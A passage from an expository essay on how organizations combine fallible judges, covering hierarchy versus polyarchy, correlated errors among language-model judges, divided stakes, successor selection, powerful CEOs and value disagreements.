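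Judges' errors might be more correlated on bad projects than on good ones. A popular misconception may lead every judge to accept the same false claim, while judges who reject a good project may each do so for a different reason. Li and Hai found such a difference for some pairs of language models, especially in checking facts and spotting misconceptions. But the average correlations they measured were nearly equal, about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, so a gap as large as 0.3 versus 0.7 is hypothetical.

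Kohli's data show a milder version of the effect. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent errors, the expected rate would be about 0.02%. Unanimity was still a good sign, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model dissented.

### Shared errors among language models

Li and Hai's measurements come from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Twenty are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other eight each come from a different provider. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing computer code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted on each item four times, once with its most likely answer and three times with some randomness.

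The median correlation between repeated samples from the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples barely reduced errors. Open-weight models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority vote among infinitely many judges, each 80% accurate, is still wrong 14% of the time.

This is consistent with Kohli's lower figure of 0.39. Li and Hai estimate the correlation between the judges' underlying doubts, whereas Kohli measured the correlation between their errors. Votes are less correlated than doubts because a yes-or-no vote records only whether a doubt is above or below a threshold. For the managers in the example, a correlation of 0.6 between doubts produces a correlation of 0.37 between votes on good products and 0.39 between votes on bad ones.

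Larger committees helped somewhat in three of Li and Hai's tasks. In code review, for example, going from 3 to 25 models reduced the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections from 0.53 to 0.46. In mathematics, the combined rate rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing in mathematics, and rejecting everything would have given a combined rate of 1.

These models answered in one word. Letting models reason first does not reliably make their errors less correlated. When Li and Hai tried it, the estimated correlation on bad cases fell in all four tasks for the open-weight models, though the change in mathematics was within the margin of error. For the eight commercial models, it barely changed on the misconceptions task, falling from 0.78 to 0.76. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

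Another measure of shared error is how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and found a rate of 60%, where random choice would give 33%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, reports a rate of 87%. In that test, the majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting can't identify which one.

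Repeated runs do not expose such errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, they usually gave that answer consistently across runs. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. A committee of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than a committee of mediocre ones.

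A committee of more accurate judges may be better even if its members share more errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Mixing model families

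Choosing models from different developers appears to reduce shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after accounting for the models' abilities.

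Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a real reduction in correlation may achieve little. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the false-acceptance rate of a hierarchy of two, and only the second term depends on the correlation, r. For two of the example's managers, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false acceptances from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering each manager's pB from 0.30 to 0.25 while leaving r at 0.36 reduces them to 13.0%.

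Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. Simple classifiers called probes read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

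Probes had a lower rate of shared false acceptances than written answers, 9.1% compared with 13.3%. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

Diversity helps when it doesn't require using less accurate judges. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared three answers from one strong model with one answer from each of three different models of similar quality. The mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, majority votes were on average less accurate than the best model, because the weaker models could outvote it.

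### When every judge is wrong

A hierarchy's false acceptances and a polyarchy's false rejections both depend on how often all the judges are wrong at once. Chen proves that with three or more judges, this rate can't be worked out from individual error rates and the correlations between pairs alone.

Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems they all attempted. A one-factor model like Li and Hai's, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%. The underestimate was negligible for pairs and grew with the number of models. With only 17 such problems, the ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain, but Chen puts it between 1.7 and 3.4. In a separate set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on five, about three times as many as the one-factor model predicted.

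Chen explains the gap with a model similar to the copying example. All the judges get the same small share of problems wrong, and they err independently on the rest. If that is right, long hierarchies and large polyarchies have a minimum error rate that adding judges cannot reduce.

How often models all fail together also depends on the question format. When Chen asked 52 models multiple-choice questions in science, at least one was right on every question, perhaps partly by luck. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, all of them failed on 10. Lucky guesses are even more likely in yes-or-no decisions, so Chen's figures for mathematics may overstate the risk of shared errors in approvals. But Kohli's nine models chose from only three options and were still all wrong on 5.1% of items.

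Hiring shows the effect on a polyarchy, since an applicant needs only one firm to say yes. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Twenty firms with different models therefore offer far fewer than twenty separate chances, and many principals who all consulted the same AI would offer fewer still. The 20% is not a rate of false rejection, since some of those applicants were surely unsuitable.

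### Choosing a rule for judges who err together

Choosing the right number of approvals is worthwhile even when judges share errors. Li and Hai used half of their items to estimate each model's error rates and correlations, chose thresholds for committees of three to nine members, and tested those thresholds on the other half. They varied the relative weight of the two mistakes, the same ratio as Sah and Stiglitz's β, from 0.25 to 4.

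| How the committee set its threshold | Average loss on new items |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from taking costs into account, and one-fifth from modelling correlation. The second gain was smaller even though the methods with and without correlation chose different thresholds in 41% of cases. An organization that knows its costs but has no data on correlation can still get most of the benefit by using the formulas for independent judges.

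Estimating the correlation between judges' errors normally requires cases with known answers, which many organizations lack. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial substitute. They present two models with a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. It would therefore miss most of the errors shared by models trained to be consistent.

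*RECURSIVE ORGANIZATION IMPROVEMENT* (Wang, 2026) compares reviewers who copy a colleague's visible verdict with reviewers who make the same mistake privately. With one proposer and one equally accurate reviewer, the two cases can produce identical records, so an organization can't tell them apart by studying past votes. The difference still matters because hiding the verdicts until everyone has voted prevents copying but doesn't fix private errors that are already alike.

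In one of Wang's simulations, an AI agent makes a proposal and three others review it. Each agent is right 90% of the time, and their private errors are slightly dependent. If the reviewers never copy, the majority errs in 3.5% of cases. If they have an 80% chance of copying what they see, the majority errs in 9.6% of cases, almost as often as a single agent. The share of unanimous votes also rises, from 69% to 91%. Blind voting brings the error rate back to 3.5%.

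When judges make the same private errors, adding a different kind of judge can help. Wang also looked for the most accurate arrangement under a fixed budget when people err 20% of the time, agents err 10% of the time, and a person's judgment costs four times as much as an agent's. If the agents erred independently, the best arrangement was seven agents voting blind. If their errors were identical, it was one person and one agent, with a second person to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues tested this procedure, and by their formula it errs 7.2% of the time, compared with 10% for any number of identical agents. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because Wang assumes that people err independently of one another, and the people in Berger and colleagues' data did not.

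## Decisions that bind everyone and decisions that bind only one's own share

When many people decide separately, each decision may bind everyone or only the decider's own share. Suppose five states of equal size share an island. One is considering releasing an insect that eats a troublesome weed. The insect will cross borders, so if any one state releases it, all five must live with it. Each state also chooses how its schools teach reading, and a bad method harms only that state's pupils.

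The states have a *common stake* in the insect decision, because one approval commits everyone, but *divided stakes* in the schools decision, because each approval commits only one fifth of the island. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy has a common stake, because a project that either firm accepts goes ahead in full and its whole gain or loss counts. Their formula for a polyarchy's false acceptances therefore has little relevance to the schools.

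### One bad project, five states

Suppose a proposal is bad, and each state would approve it with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

| Who decides | Chance that anyone suffers | Average share that suffers | Chance that everyone suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, for all | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Any one state can commit all | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| All five must agree | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
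| Each state for itself | 83% | 30% | 0.24% |

When each state decides for itself, at least one state is harmed as often as in a polyarchy, but all of them are harmed only as often as in a hierarchy. The average harm is the same as if one state had decided for all. However, a single decider harms either no state or every state on the island, while five separate deciders harm one or two states in about two cases out of three.

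The benefits of good projects spread out in the same way. If each decider approves a good project with probability 0.8, an average of 80% of the island benefits, whether one decider chooses for the whole island or five states each choose for themselves. With five, the whole island benefits 33% of the time, and no state benefits about once in 3,000 times.

If all the states copied one state half the time, the average harm would stay at 30%, but everyone would suffer in 15% of cases.

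Sah makes the same comparison with money. If a society divides its wealth equally among several investment managers who act independently, its future wealth is the same on average as under one manager but varies less. This assumes no economies of scale, so two managers with half the money each do as well as one equally able manager with all of it. Sah applies the idea to political authority. A highly centralized country may get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or one like Idi Amin of Uganda, while in a country with many leaders of limited powers, each leader's talents and failings have less effect.

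### When the spread matters

Whether dividing the stakes is worthwhile depends on how value rises with the share of the island that escapes harm. In this table, the proposal is again bad, and a completely unharmed island is worth 1.

| Value of what escapes harm | One decider | Five deciders, a fifth each |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Square root of the share | 0.70 | 0.83 |
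| Full value if any share survives | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Square of the share | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| No value unless everything survives | 0.70 | 0.17 |

If value is proportional to the share, only the average matters, and the two arrangements are equally good. Division helps when the first part saved is worth more than the last. When states choose which crops to plant, for example, the first fifth of the harvest prevents a famine, while the last fifth feeds livestock. Similarly, an old variety of wheat survives as long as one state still grows it. Division does harm when the parts are worth much more together, as with a quarantine against cattle disease that fails if one state lets the disease in.

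The case for dividing decisions is stronger when losses are irreversible, especially if decisions recur. Suppose the states face three bad proposals in a row, and a state that accepts one is ruined for good. A single decider leaves the island intact 34% of the time. With five deciders, the average share that survives is also 34%, but at least one state survives 88% of the time.

If survivors can rebuild the ruined states before the next proposal arrives, division raises the average too. The island is then lost only if all five states err at once. After three proposals, 70% of the island is intact on average, compared with 34% under one decider, whose error would leave no survivors to rebuild.

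Sah adds that losses can lead to further losses. If a country's credit rating falls below a certain threshold, borrowing becomes very expensive for years, projects in progress stop, and the financial system suffers lasting damage. One bad dictator can push a country below such a threshold within a few periods. Sah concludes that centralized societies will fall further behind over time, even if centralization brings significant economies of scale.

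That conclusion depends on the threshold for collapse. If the island collapses once three of its five states are ruined, the chance of collapse from one bad proposal is 16% with divided stakes and 30% with a single decider. If losing two states is enough, the chance with divided stakes rises to 47%, while the chance with a single decider stays at 30%. A society that can survive almost any partial failure should therefore divide its risks, but one that needs nearly all its parts may do better with a single decider.

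### Learning from the neighbours

Separate deciders can also compare results. Stiglitz points out that a monopoly may not know whether it is efficient, because it has no other company to compare itself with. The best way to find out what a telephone call from New York to Chicago should cost is to see what another company can provide it for.

Suppose a good reading method gains the island 1 for each year that every school uses it, and a bad one loses 1. Half the methods are good, and a year's use shows which ones. Over ten years, a single ministry that drops bad methods after the first year gains an average of 3.85 per method it considers. Its largest loss comes from rejecting a fifth of the good methods, because it never sees how they would have worked. Five separate states gain an average of 4.75 between them if they copy their neighbours' successes, because almost every good method gets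 a trial somewhere.

A central ministry can gain most of this advantage by experimenting. If it tried every method in one state for a year before deciding, it would earn 4.5. Stiglitz likewise notes that a telephone monopoly can organize contests among its own operators. But the ministry can only compare methods or schools this way, not itself with another ministry, because there is no other.

### Spillovers and projects that need everyone

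Most decisions affect other people to some degree. Suppose a bad project spreads from the state that adopts it to the whole island with probability s. If s is 0.1, the average share that suffers rises from 30% to 38%, because each state's four neighbours may now harm it too. The chance that everyone suffers rises from 0.24% to 14%. When s reaches about 0.23, the five states are as likely to harm the whole island as a single decider is, and the average share that suffers is 47%. Above that value, dividing the decision is worse on both measures.

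Geoengineering is an extreme case. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. This might cost around $8 billion a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it. The particles would also change the weather elsewhere. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" externality because the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. It is the opposite of the free-rider problem in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where countries leave the expense to others.

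Division also duplicates effort. Stiglitz analyses two firms that could each enter a market with room for only one. Each knows its own costs but not its rival's, and is equally likely to have high or low costs. If entry costs a tenth of what a high-cost firm would earn alone, his equations imply that both enter at once in 81% of cases. An office that picked a firm at random would avoid this waste, but in a quarter of cases it would pick a high-cost firm when a low-cost one was available.

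Stiglitz thinks this helps explain why countries turn to central control in wartime. Delay is especially harmful in war, and a coordinator can make sure people who depend on one another's information finish their work at the same time. Choosing badly among firms also does less harm at first, because peacetime competition has already eliminated many of the inefficient ones. This advantage fades as the emergency continues.

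Lenin hoped the "whole of society would become a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners of collective farming expected large gains from coordination and scale. Sah replies that coordination causes delays, because each decision must wait for others, and requires communication, which is itself fallible.

A need for coordination does not always call for central control. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a firm whose division managers know their local conditions but may misreport them. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be better even when coordination is extremely important. Evidence from one large retailer is less favourable to delegation. Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, found that managers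 in more volatile local markets had more authority only where their units had little need to coordinate. Where that need was high, volatility was associated with more centralization.

### Leaders who choose their successors

The examples so far assume that all decision-makers are equally good. In practice, some are better than others, and current leaders often choose their successors. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, examine the consequences of choosing leaders this way.

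In their model, a good manager picks a good successor with probability q₁, and a bad manager does so with a lower probability, q₂. In a centralized organization, the boss chooses the next boss and all the next subordinates. In a decentralized one, each manager chooses only his or her own successor. In the long run, the chance that any given manager is good is

q₂/(1 − q₁ + q₂)

in both organizations. If q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.3, it is 60%, so an organization with five managers has three good ones on average, however it chooses them.

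The spread differs because a centralized boss's ability affects every appointment.

| | One boss appoints all five | Each manager appoints one successor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of good managers | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Chance that all five are good | 19.8% | 7.8% |
| Chance that all five are bad | 6.7% | 1.0% |

Which organization produces more depends on how managers' abilities combine. Decentralization is better on average if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and centralization is better if each adds more. Suppose one good manager is enough to keep the firm running. The decentralized firm has at least one 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the centralized firm. If the work needs five good managers, the centralized firm is more than twice as likely to have them. Sah and Stiglitz add that people who dislike risk may prefer decentralization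 even when centralization has the higher average output.

Sah doubts that a society with only a few powerful positions can make up for their small number by taking more care in filling them. He discusses the examinations for the Chinese imperial bureaucracy, which emperors sometimes supervised themselves, and the small elite civil services that Britain set up to govern its colonies. He agrees that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism. But candidates learn to pass the test through coaching, and tests change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. A larger group of leaders is more likely to include someone with the right abilities when circumstances change.

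The model also leaves out dismissal. A board that could recognize and remove a bad boss would avoid the worst outcomes of centralization and keep the best.

### Powerful chief executives

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tests whether concentrated power makes company results more variable, using data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 companies in the 1998 Fortune 500. It counts chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only company executive on the board, or held all the top titles.

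Monthly stock returns were about 22% more volatile at companies run by a founder than at otherwise similar ones. The other two signs of power were also associated with more volatile returns, but less clearly. The effects appeared mainly in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, such as industrial machinery. In industries with little freedom, such as petroleum products, power made almost no difference to volatility. This supports the theory, since a chief executive's mistakes can affect results only where there are choices to make.

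Companies with powerful chief executives were among both the best and the worst performers, and Adams and colleagues found no evidence that they did worse on average. The finding about the average is less certain than the finding that their performance varied more, because the sample could not include companies that collapsed before 1998. If powerful chief executives cause more extreme failures, companies with such executives would be overrepresented among those missing.

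Boards might also give one person more power because of a crisis or a triumph, which would reverse cause and effect. Adams and colleagues found that extreme returns tended to follow a chief executive becoming the only insider on the board, but did not make that change more likely. For founders, they used the number of founders and whether those founders had died before 1992 to predict whether a founder would be in charge. This raised the estimated effect about fourfold, which would mean that having a founder in charge nearly doubles a company's volatility. An effect that large suggests that founders' companies also differ in other ways.

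When a chief executive has less power, other executives share in decisions that still bind the whole company, so these companies are not an example of divided stakes. The study therefore supports the broader claim that results vary more when fewer people decide.

Even this claim has exceptions when colleagues share their biases. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, either a panel of eight or one executive makes each company's final hiring decisions. When panel members' biases are independent, using one executive increases the variation between companies in how many people they hire from a particular group, from 8.4 to 13.9 percentage points. When the biases are correlated at 0.8, using one executive reduces it from 17.5 to 15.0 points, but the people hired are less likely to succeed.

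Later research examines when a powerful chief executive is worth the risk. *The Case for Powerful CEOs*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes work by Phillips, who found that companies in fast-changing product markets were more likely to benefit from having a powerful CEO.

Countries show a similar pattern. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and varied more over time within autocracies. Both the fastest- and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies. The Bet On It blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that the variance in their data was 4.5 times larger for dictatorships, though it casts doubt on the figures from Communist countries.

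This helps explain why South Korea and Singapore are poor evidence that countries do better under strong rulers. Sah notes that most developing countries had highly centralized governments in the decades after the Second World War, and that most of them did badly.

But the cause need not be the quality of individual rulers. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, lists two other explanations: autocratic systems may differ from one another more than democratic ones do, whoever is in charge, or democracies may be better at absorbing shocks from outside politics.

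### If the project is a ban

Whether a decision structure is a hierarchy or a polyarchy depends on what counts as the project. Suppose the five states must decide about a pesticide that drifts across their borders. A polyarchy lets any one state spray it if the project is spraying, but lets any one state ban it everywhere if the project is a ban.

The second polyarchy gives every state a veto over spraying, so it makes the same kind of mistakes as a hierarchy. If the pesticide is harmful and each state has a 30% chance of judging it safe, somebody sprays it 83% of the time under the first polyarchy and 0.24% under the second.

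If spraying needs k approvals out of n, then n − k + 1 objections are enough to prevent it. With five states, if one approval permits spraying, a ban needs all five to object. Only a simple majority of an odd number of voters requires as many votes to permit spraying as to prevent it. Falsely accepting a harmful pesticide is the same mistake as falsely rejecting a useful ban, so the name of the error depends on whether the vote is on spraying or on a ban.

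One can therefore test claims such as "polyarchies are reckless" or "hierarchies are safe" by restating the proposal as its opposite and checking whether the claim still holds. The unilateralist's curse passes this test, because Bostrom and colleagues describe it separately for people who can act alone and people who can block alone. The point about divided stakes also passes. If each state decides only about a pesticide that stays on its own fields, it makes no difference whether the question is to permit the pesticide or to ban it.

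### Starting, stopping and undoing

The test treats doing something and preventing it as symmetric, but they may not be once time passes. Suppose a single government decides about the insect and makes a fresh judgment every year. If the release is a mistake that it would approve with probability 0.3 each time, the chance that it releases the insect within five years is 83%. The chance would be the same if five such governments could each release it today. Because only a refusal can be reversed here, repeated decisions by one judge work like a polyarchy.

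When stopping is irreversible, repeated decisions work like a hierarchy. Suppose the government runs a useful breeding programme for a rare bird, and the bird will die out if the programme lapses. If the government renews the programme each year with probability 0.8, the programme has a 33% chance of lasting five years. If the government could restart it after a mistake, the programme would run in 80% of years. These figures assume that the government's errors are independent from year to year. If it made the same mistake every time, reconsidering would not change the outcome.

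Weitzman proposes that countries vote on how much to cool the planet through geoengineering. An increase would require a large majority, and a decrease only a minority. Suppose too much cooling harms a country three times as much as an equal shortfall. The total harm is then smallest when a quarter of the countries want less cooling and three-quarters want more. Countries reach that level if an increase needs more than three-quarters of the votes and a decrease needs more than a quarter. Weitzman describes the paper as exploratory, and its model makes strong assumptions.

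Predicting which mistakes an arrangement will produce requires knowing what happens if nobody acts and who can start, stop and undo the project.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the insect | No insect | Any state, for all | Nobody, once it spreads | No |
| New reading method | The old method continues | Each state, for itself | The same state | Yes, for future pupils |
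| Geoengineering without a treaty | No added cooling | Any country with the means | All such countries together | The cooling fades, but damage may last |

Geoengineering combines both structures. Any capable country can start, as in a polyarchy, but stopping requires every capable country to agree, as in a hierarchy, because any one of them could continue alone. The cooling would not last long unless new particles were added to the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C, and temperatures returned to their earlier level within a few years.

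## When deciders differ in values and not only in judgment

Sah and Stiglitz assume that an organization's members share the same values and differ only in their judgments. One manager may still expect a good project to earn $1 million and another $3 million. Sah and Stiglitz note that their result on honest voting still holds despite such differences, as long as every member counts a good project as a gain and a bad one as a loss.

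Suppose two states must decide whether to build a dam that would bring cheap power but flood a valley of old villages. They make identical forecasts, but only one thinks the power is worth the loss of the villages. Whether the dam is a good project depends on which state's values are used, so the formula for expected value has no single answer.

The formulas for acceptance still work, because they don't depend on what "good" means. If the two states independently approve the dam with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a hierarchy accepts it 18% of the time and a polyarchy 92%. The state more likely to approve the dam will see the higher rate as a fall in false rejections, while the other will see it as a rise in false acceptances.

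### If there is a standard to get wrong

Perhaps one of the states is mistaken. There may be a moral truth about the dam or, less ambitiously, a verdict that both states would endorse if they thought carefully enough. The best argument for this view is that people treat their own values as something they can get wrong. Someone who defended slavery and later condemned it does not usually call this a change of taste.

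On this view, a value error is one more source of false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose a decider has the wrong standard with probability v, and then takes every good project for a bad one and vice versa. The chance that this decider approves a good project is

(1 − v)·pG + v·pB

and the chance of approving a bad one is the same with pG and pB exchanged. If v is 0.1, the example's managers approve 75% of good projects and 35% of bad ones, instead of 80% and 30%. The models then apply with the new numbers. With equal stakes and half the projects good, one such manager is worth 0.20 per project and a majority of three is worth 0.28, so voting can correct mistaken values as well as mistaken forecasts.

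This works only if the managers' value errors are independent and not too common. Sah and Stiglitz say that enough judges can reach perfect decisions unless their judgments are "purely random (or worse)". If v is 0.5, these managers approve 55% of good projects and 55% of bad ones, so their votes carry no information. If v is 0.7, one manager approves 45% of good projects and 65% of bad ones. A majority of three does worse, approving 43% and 72%, and a larger committee would do worse than that.

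A firm would soon notice from its sales if its managers' forecasts were worse than chance, and could profit by doing the opposite of what they advised. A society has no similar measure to show that its values are worse than chance on some question. Its members also probably learned their values from similar parents, schools and books, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Defining the standard as what people would endorse on reflection also has a problem, because the two states might reach different conclusions after careful thought. Each would then have a standard it could fail to meet, but they would not share one.

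### If each decider has a separate standard

The case for separate standards rests on disagreements that remain after the evidence is in. The two states may agree on how much power the dam would produce and how many families would have to move, hear each other out for years, and still weigh these things differently. When a firm's product fails, poor sales show that the manager who approved it was wrong, but no later measurement of the flooded valley would show which state was wrong about the dam. Someone who calls one state mistaken may only be siding with the other.

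The formulas still work from one decider's point of view. Suppose A and B are both like the example's managers, but would classify only a share q of projects the same way if they knew all the facts. To A, B is like a colleague who has the wrong standard with probability 1 − q. Suppose also that half the projects are good by A's standard and the stakes are equal. A hierarchy with B is then worth 0.275q to A, while deciding alone is worth 0.25. A therefore gains from B's veto only if the two would agree on more than 91% of projects.

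B can make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion about A. The models can then show which structure is best for A and which is best for B, but not which is best overall.

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) starts from this situation. He asks how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone, and judges each rule by how well it serves an individual's own values. The community can fail a member by imposing a policy the member opposes or by not adopting one the member supports. These outcomes take the place of false acceptances and false rejections. The table shows how often each occurs in a community of five if each member supports a proposal half the time, independently of the others.

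| Approvals needed | Member opposes it, but it passes | Member supports it, but it fails | Member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 46.9% | 0% | 46.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

A member who thinks an unwanted policy is as bad as a missed one should want majority rule. A member who thinks it is more than 1.5 times as bad should want four approvals, and one who thinks it is more than four times as bad should want unanimity. This resembles choosing k for a committee, except that the members, who don't yet know which votes they will lose, are looking for a rule they can all accept rather than for the right answer.

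The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock add the cost of bargaining. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they point out that a group that requires more approvals will decide against any given member less often but take longer to reach agreement. A rational member wants the rule that minimizes the combined cost of unfavorable decisions and bargaining.

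Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, gives unanimity a special status if people's own valuations are the only standard, because everyone will accept a change only if nobody expects to lose by it. Buchanan and Tullock use the example of an oil pool with many owners, each of whom has reason to pump quickly before the neighbours do. A limit on pumping could leave every owner richer, so they could all agree to it. The rule is the same as in a hierarchy, but the veto here protects people's interests instead of catching mistakes, and its holder can also use it to demand a larger share.

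In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), Rae criticizes this ideal of consensus, which he traces from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock. One difficulty is that requiring unanimity for change favours whoever prefers the present policy. If keeping that policy also required everyone's consent, a community might refuse both to change it and to keep it.

Vote counts also don't reflect how much people care. In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that nearly any system that lets strong opponents of a measure offer something to its lukewarm supporters is better than one that weights all preferences equally on each issue. Such trades have no obvious place in Sah and Stiglitz's models, where a member who traded away a vote would only discard information.

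The choice between the two views decides which of the models' conclusions still hold.

| Conclusion | With a common standard | With separate standards |
|---|---|---|
| A polyarchy accepts more than a hierarchy | Holds | Holds |
| A given portfolio has a best number of approvals | Holds, though the error rates are hard to measure | Holds only from one decider's point of view |
| Large committees approach perfection | Holds if value errors are independent and rarer than chance | Has no meaning |
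| Dividing the stakes changes the spread of results but not the average | Holds | Fails, because dividing them also improves the average |

The last row favours separate decisions. In the table above, majority rule overrules each member 31% of the time when deciders' standards differ. Members who decide only for themselves are never overruled, as long as their choices don't affect the others.

### Errors that return

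Arbuzov splits a judgment in a way that helps to show what is unusual about value errors. If q is now a project's true chance of success, a judge's estimate of it, q̂, follows

logit(q̂) = logit(q) + βx + ε

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term x describes some feature of the project, β is the judge's lasting bias towards projects with that feature, and ε is noise, which the judge draws afresh each time. A tired doctor adds noise. A doctor who always underrates pain in women adds bias.

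Asking the same judge again and averaging the answers reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose the noise and the bias each have a variance of 1, so that a single judgment has an error variance of 2. Averaging nine judgments from one judge lowers the error variance to 1.11, while averaging one judgment from each of nine judges with unrelated biases lowers it to 0.22. Even for a single second opinion, a different judge is better, since averaging the two judgments lowers the error variance to 1, compared with 1.5 for asking the same judge twice.

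A mistaken standard behaves like a bias. A state that gives no weight to old villages will overvalue this dam each time it considers it, and will overvalue the next dam too. Reviewing the same file again will not correct the standard, though new arguments or experiences may. Repeated review may even do harm, because the state can easily mistake its consistency for a sign that it is right.

However, a lasting disagreement doesn't always mean that the two sides want different things. Sah gives the example of the economists Robert Solow and George Stigler, who might hold markedly different opinions on a narrow question despite having the same data. He thinks different objectives don't easily explain this. People attend to different parts of the evidence, often without knowing it.

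Arbuzov describes how to separate the parts of an error. Having a judge score the same case repeatedly reveals the noise, comparing the scores with a known answer reveals the bias, and comparing judges case by case reveals how much of the bias they share. Only the first step is straightforward for values. If there is a common standard, nobody has a list of correct answers, and an error that all the judges share will look like agreement. Without a common standard, the part of β that comes from values reflects what the decider wants and is not an error.

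A group can also keep its values after the members who held them leave. Arbuzov simulates a team of twelve that chooses its own replacements, with two types of member who each rate applicants of their own type more highly. He does not say what the types are, but they could be two sets of values. Without this preference, a team split nine to three takes a median of 12 replacements to return to an even split. With a preference of 1 on his scale, the median is 56, and with 1.5 it is 1,331.

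### Correlation between deciders and between projects

Sah and Stiglitz assume that judgments are independent across screens and across projects. A lasting value error can break either assumption. Deciders who share a mistaken standard will be wrong together about the same project, and a single decider with a mistaken standard will be wrong about every project the standard affects.

Suppose ten bad proposals all appeal to the same mistaken standard, each decider holds that standard with probability 0.2, and nobody makes any other mistakes.

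| Who judges the ten proposals | Average number accepted | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 2 | 20% |
| Ten unrelated deciders, one proposal each | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| One panel of five unrelated deciders, by majority | 0.58 | 5.8% |
| One panel of five deciders with the same standard | 2 | 20% |

Using ten deciders instead of one leaves the average number of mistakes the same but removes the correlation between proposals, so the mistakes no longer come all at once. The panel of five makes fewer mistakes because its members' standards are unrelated, but when it errs, it errs on all ten proposals, because the same majority judges each of them. A panel whose members share a standard is no better than one decider, since it errs just as often and on all ten proposals at once.

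If losses simply add up, only the average matters, and an organization should look for deciders whose standards differ. If ten mistakes would do much more than ten times the damage of one, it should also avoid giving all ten decisions to the same panel.

### What each rule does to differing utilities

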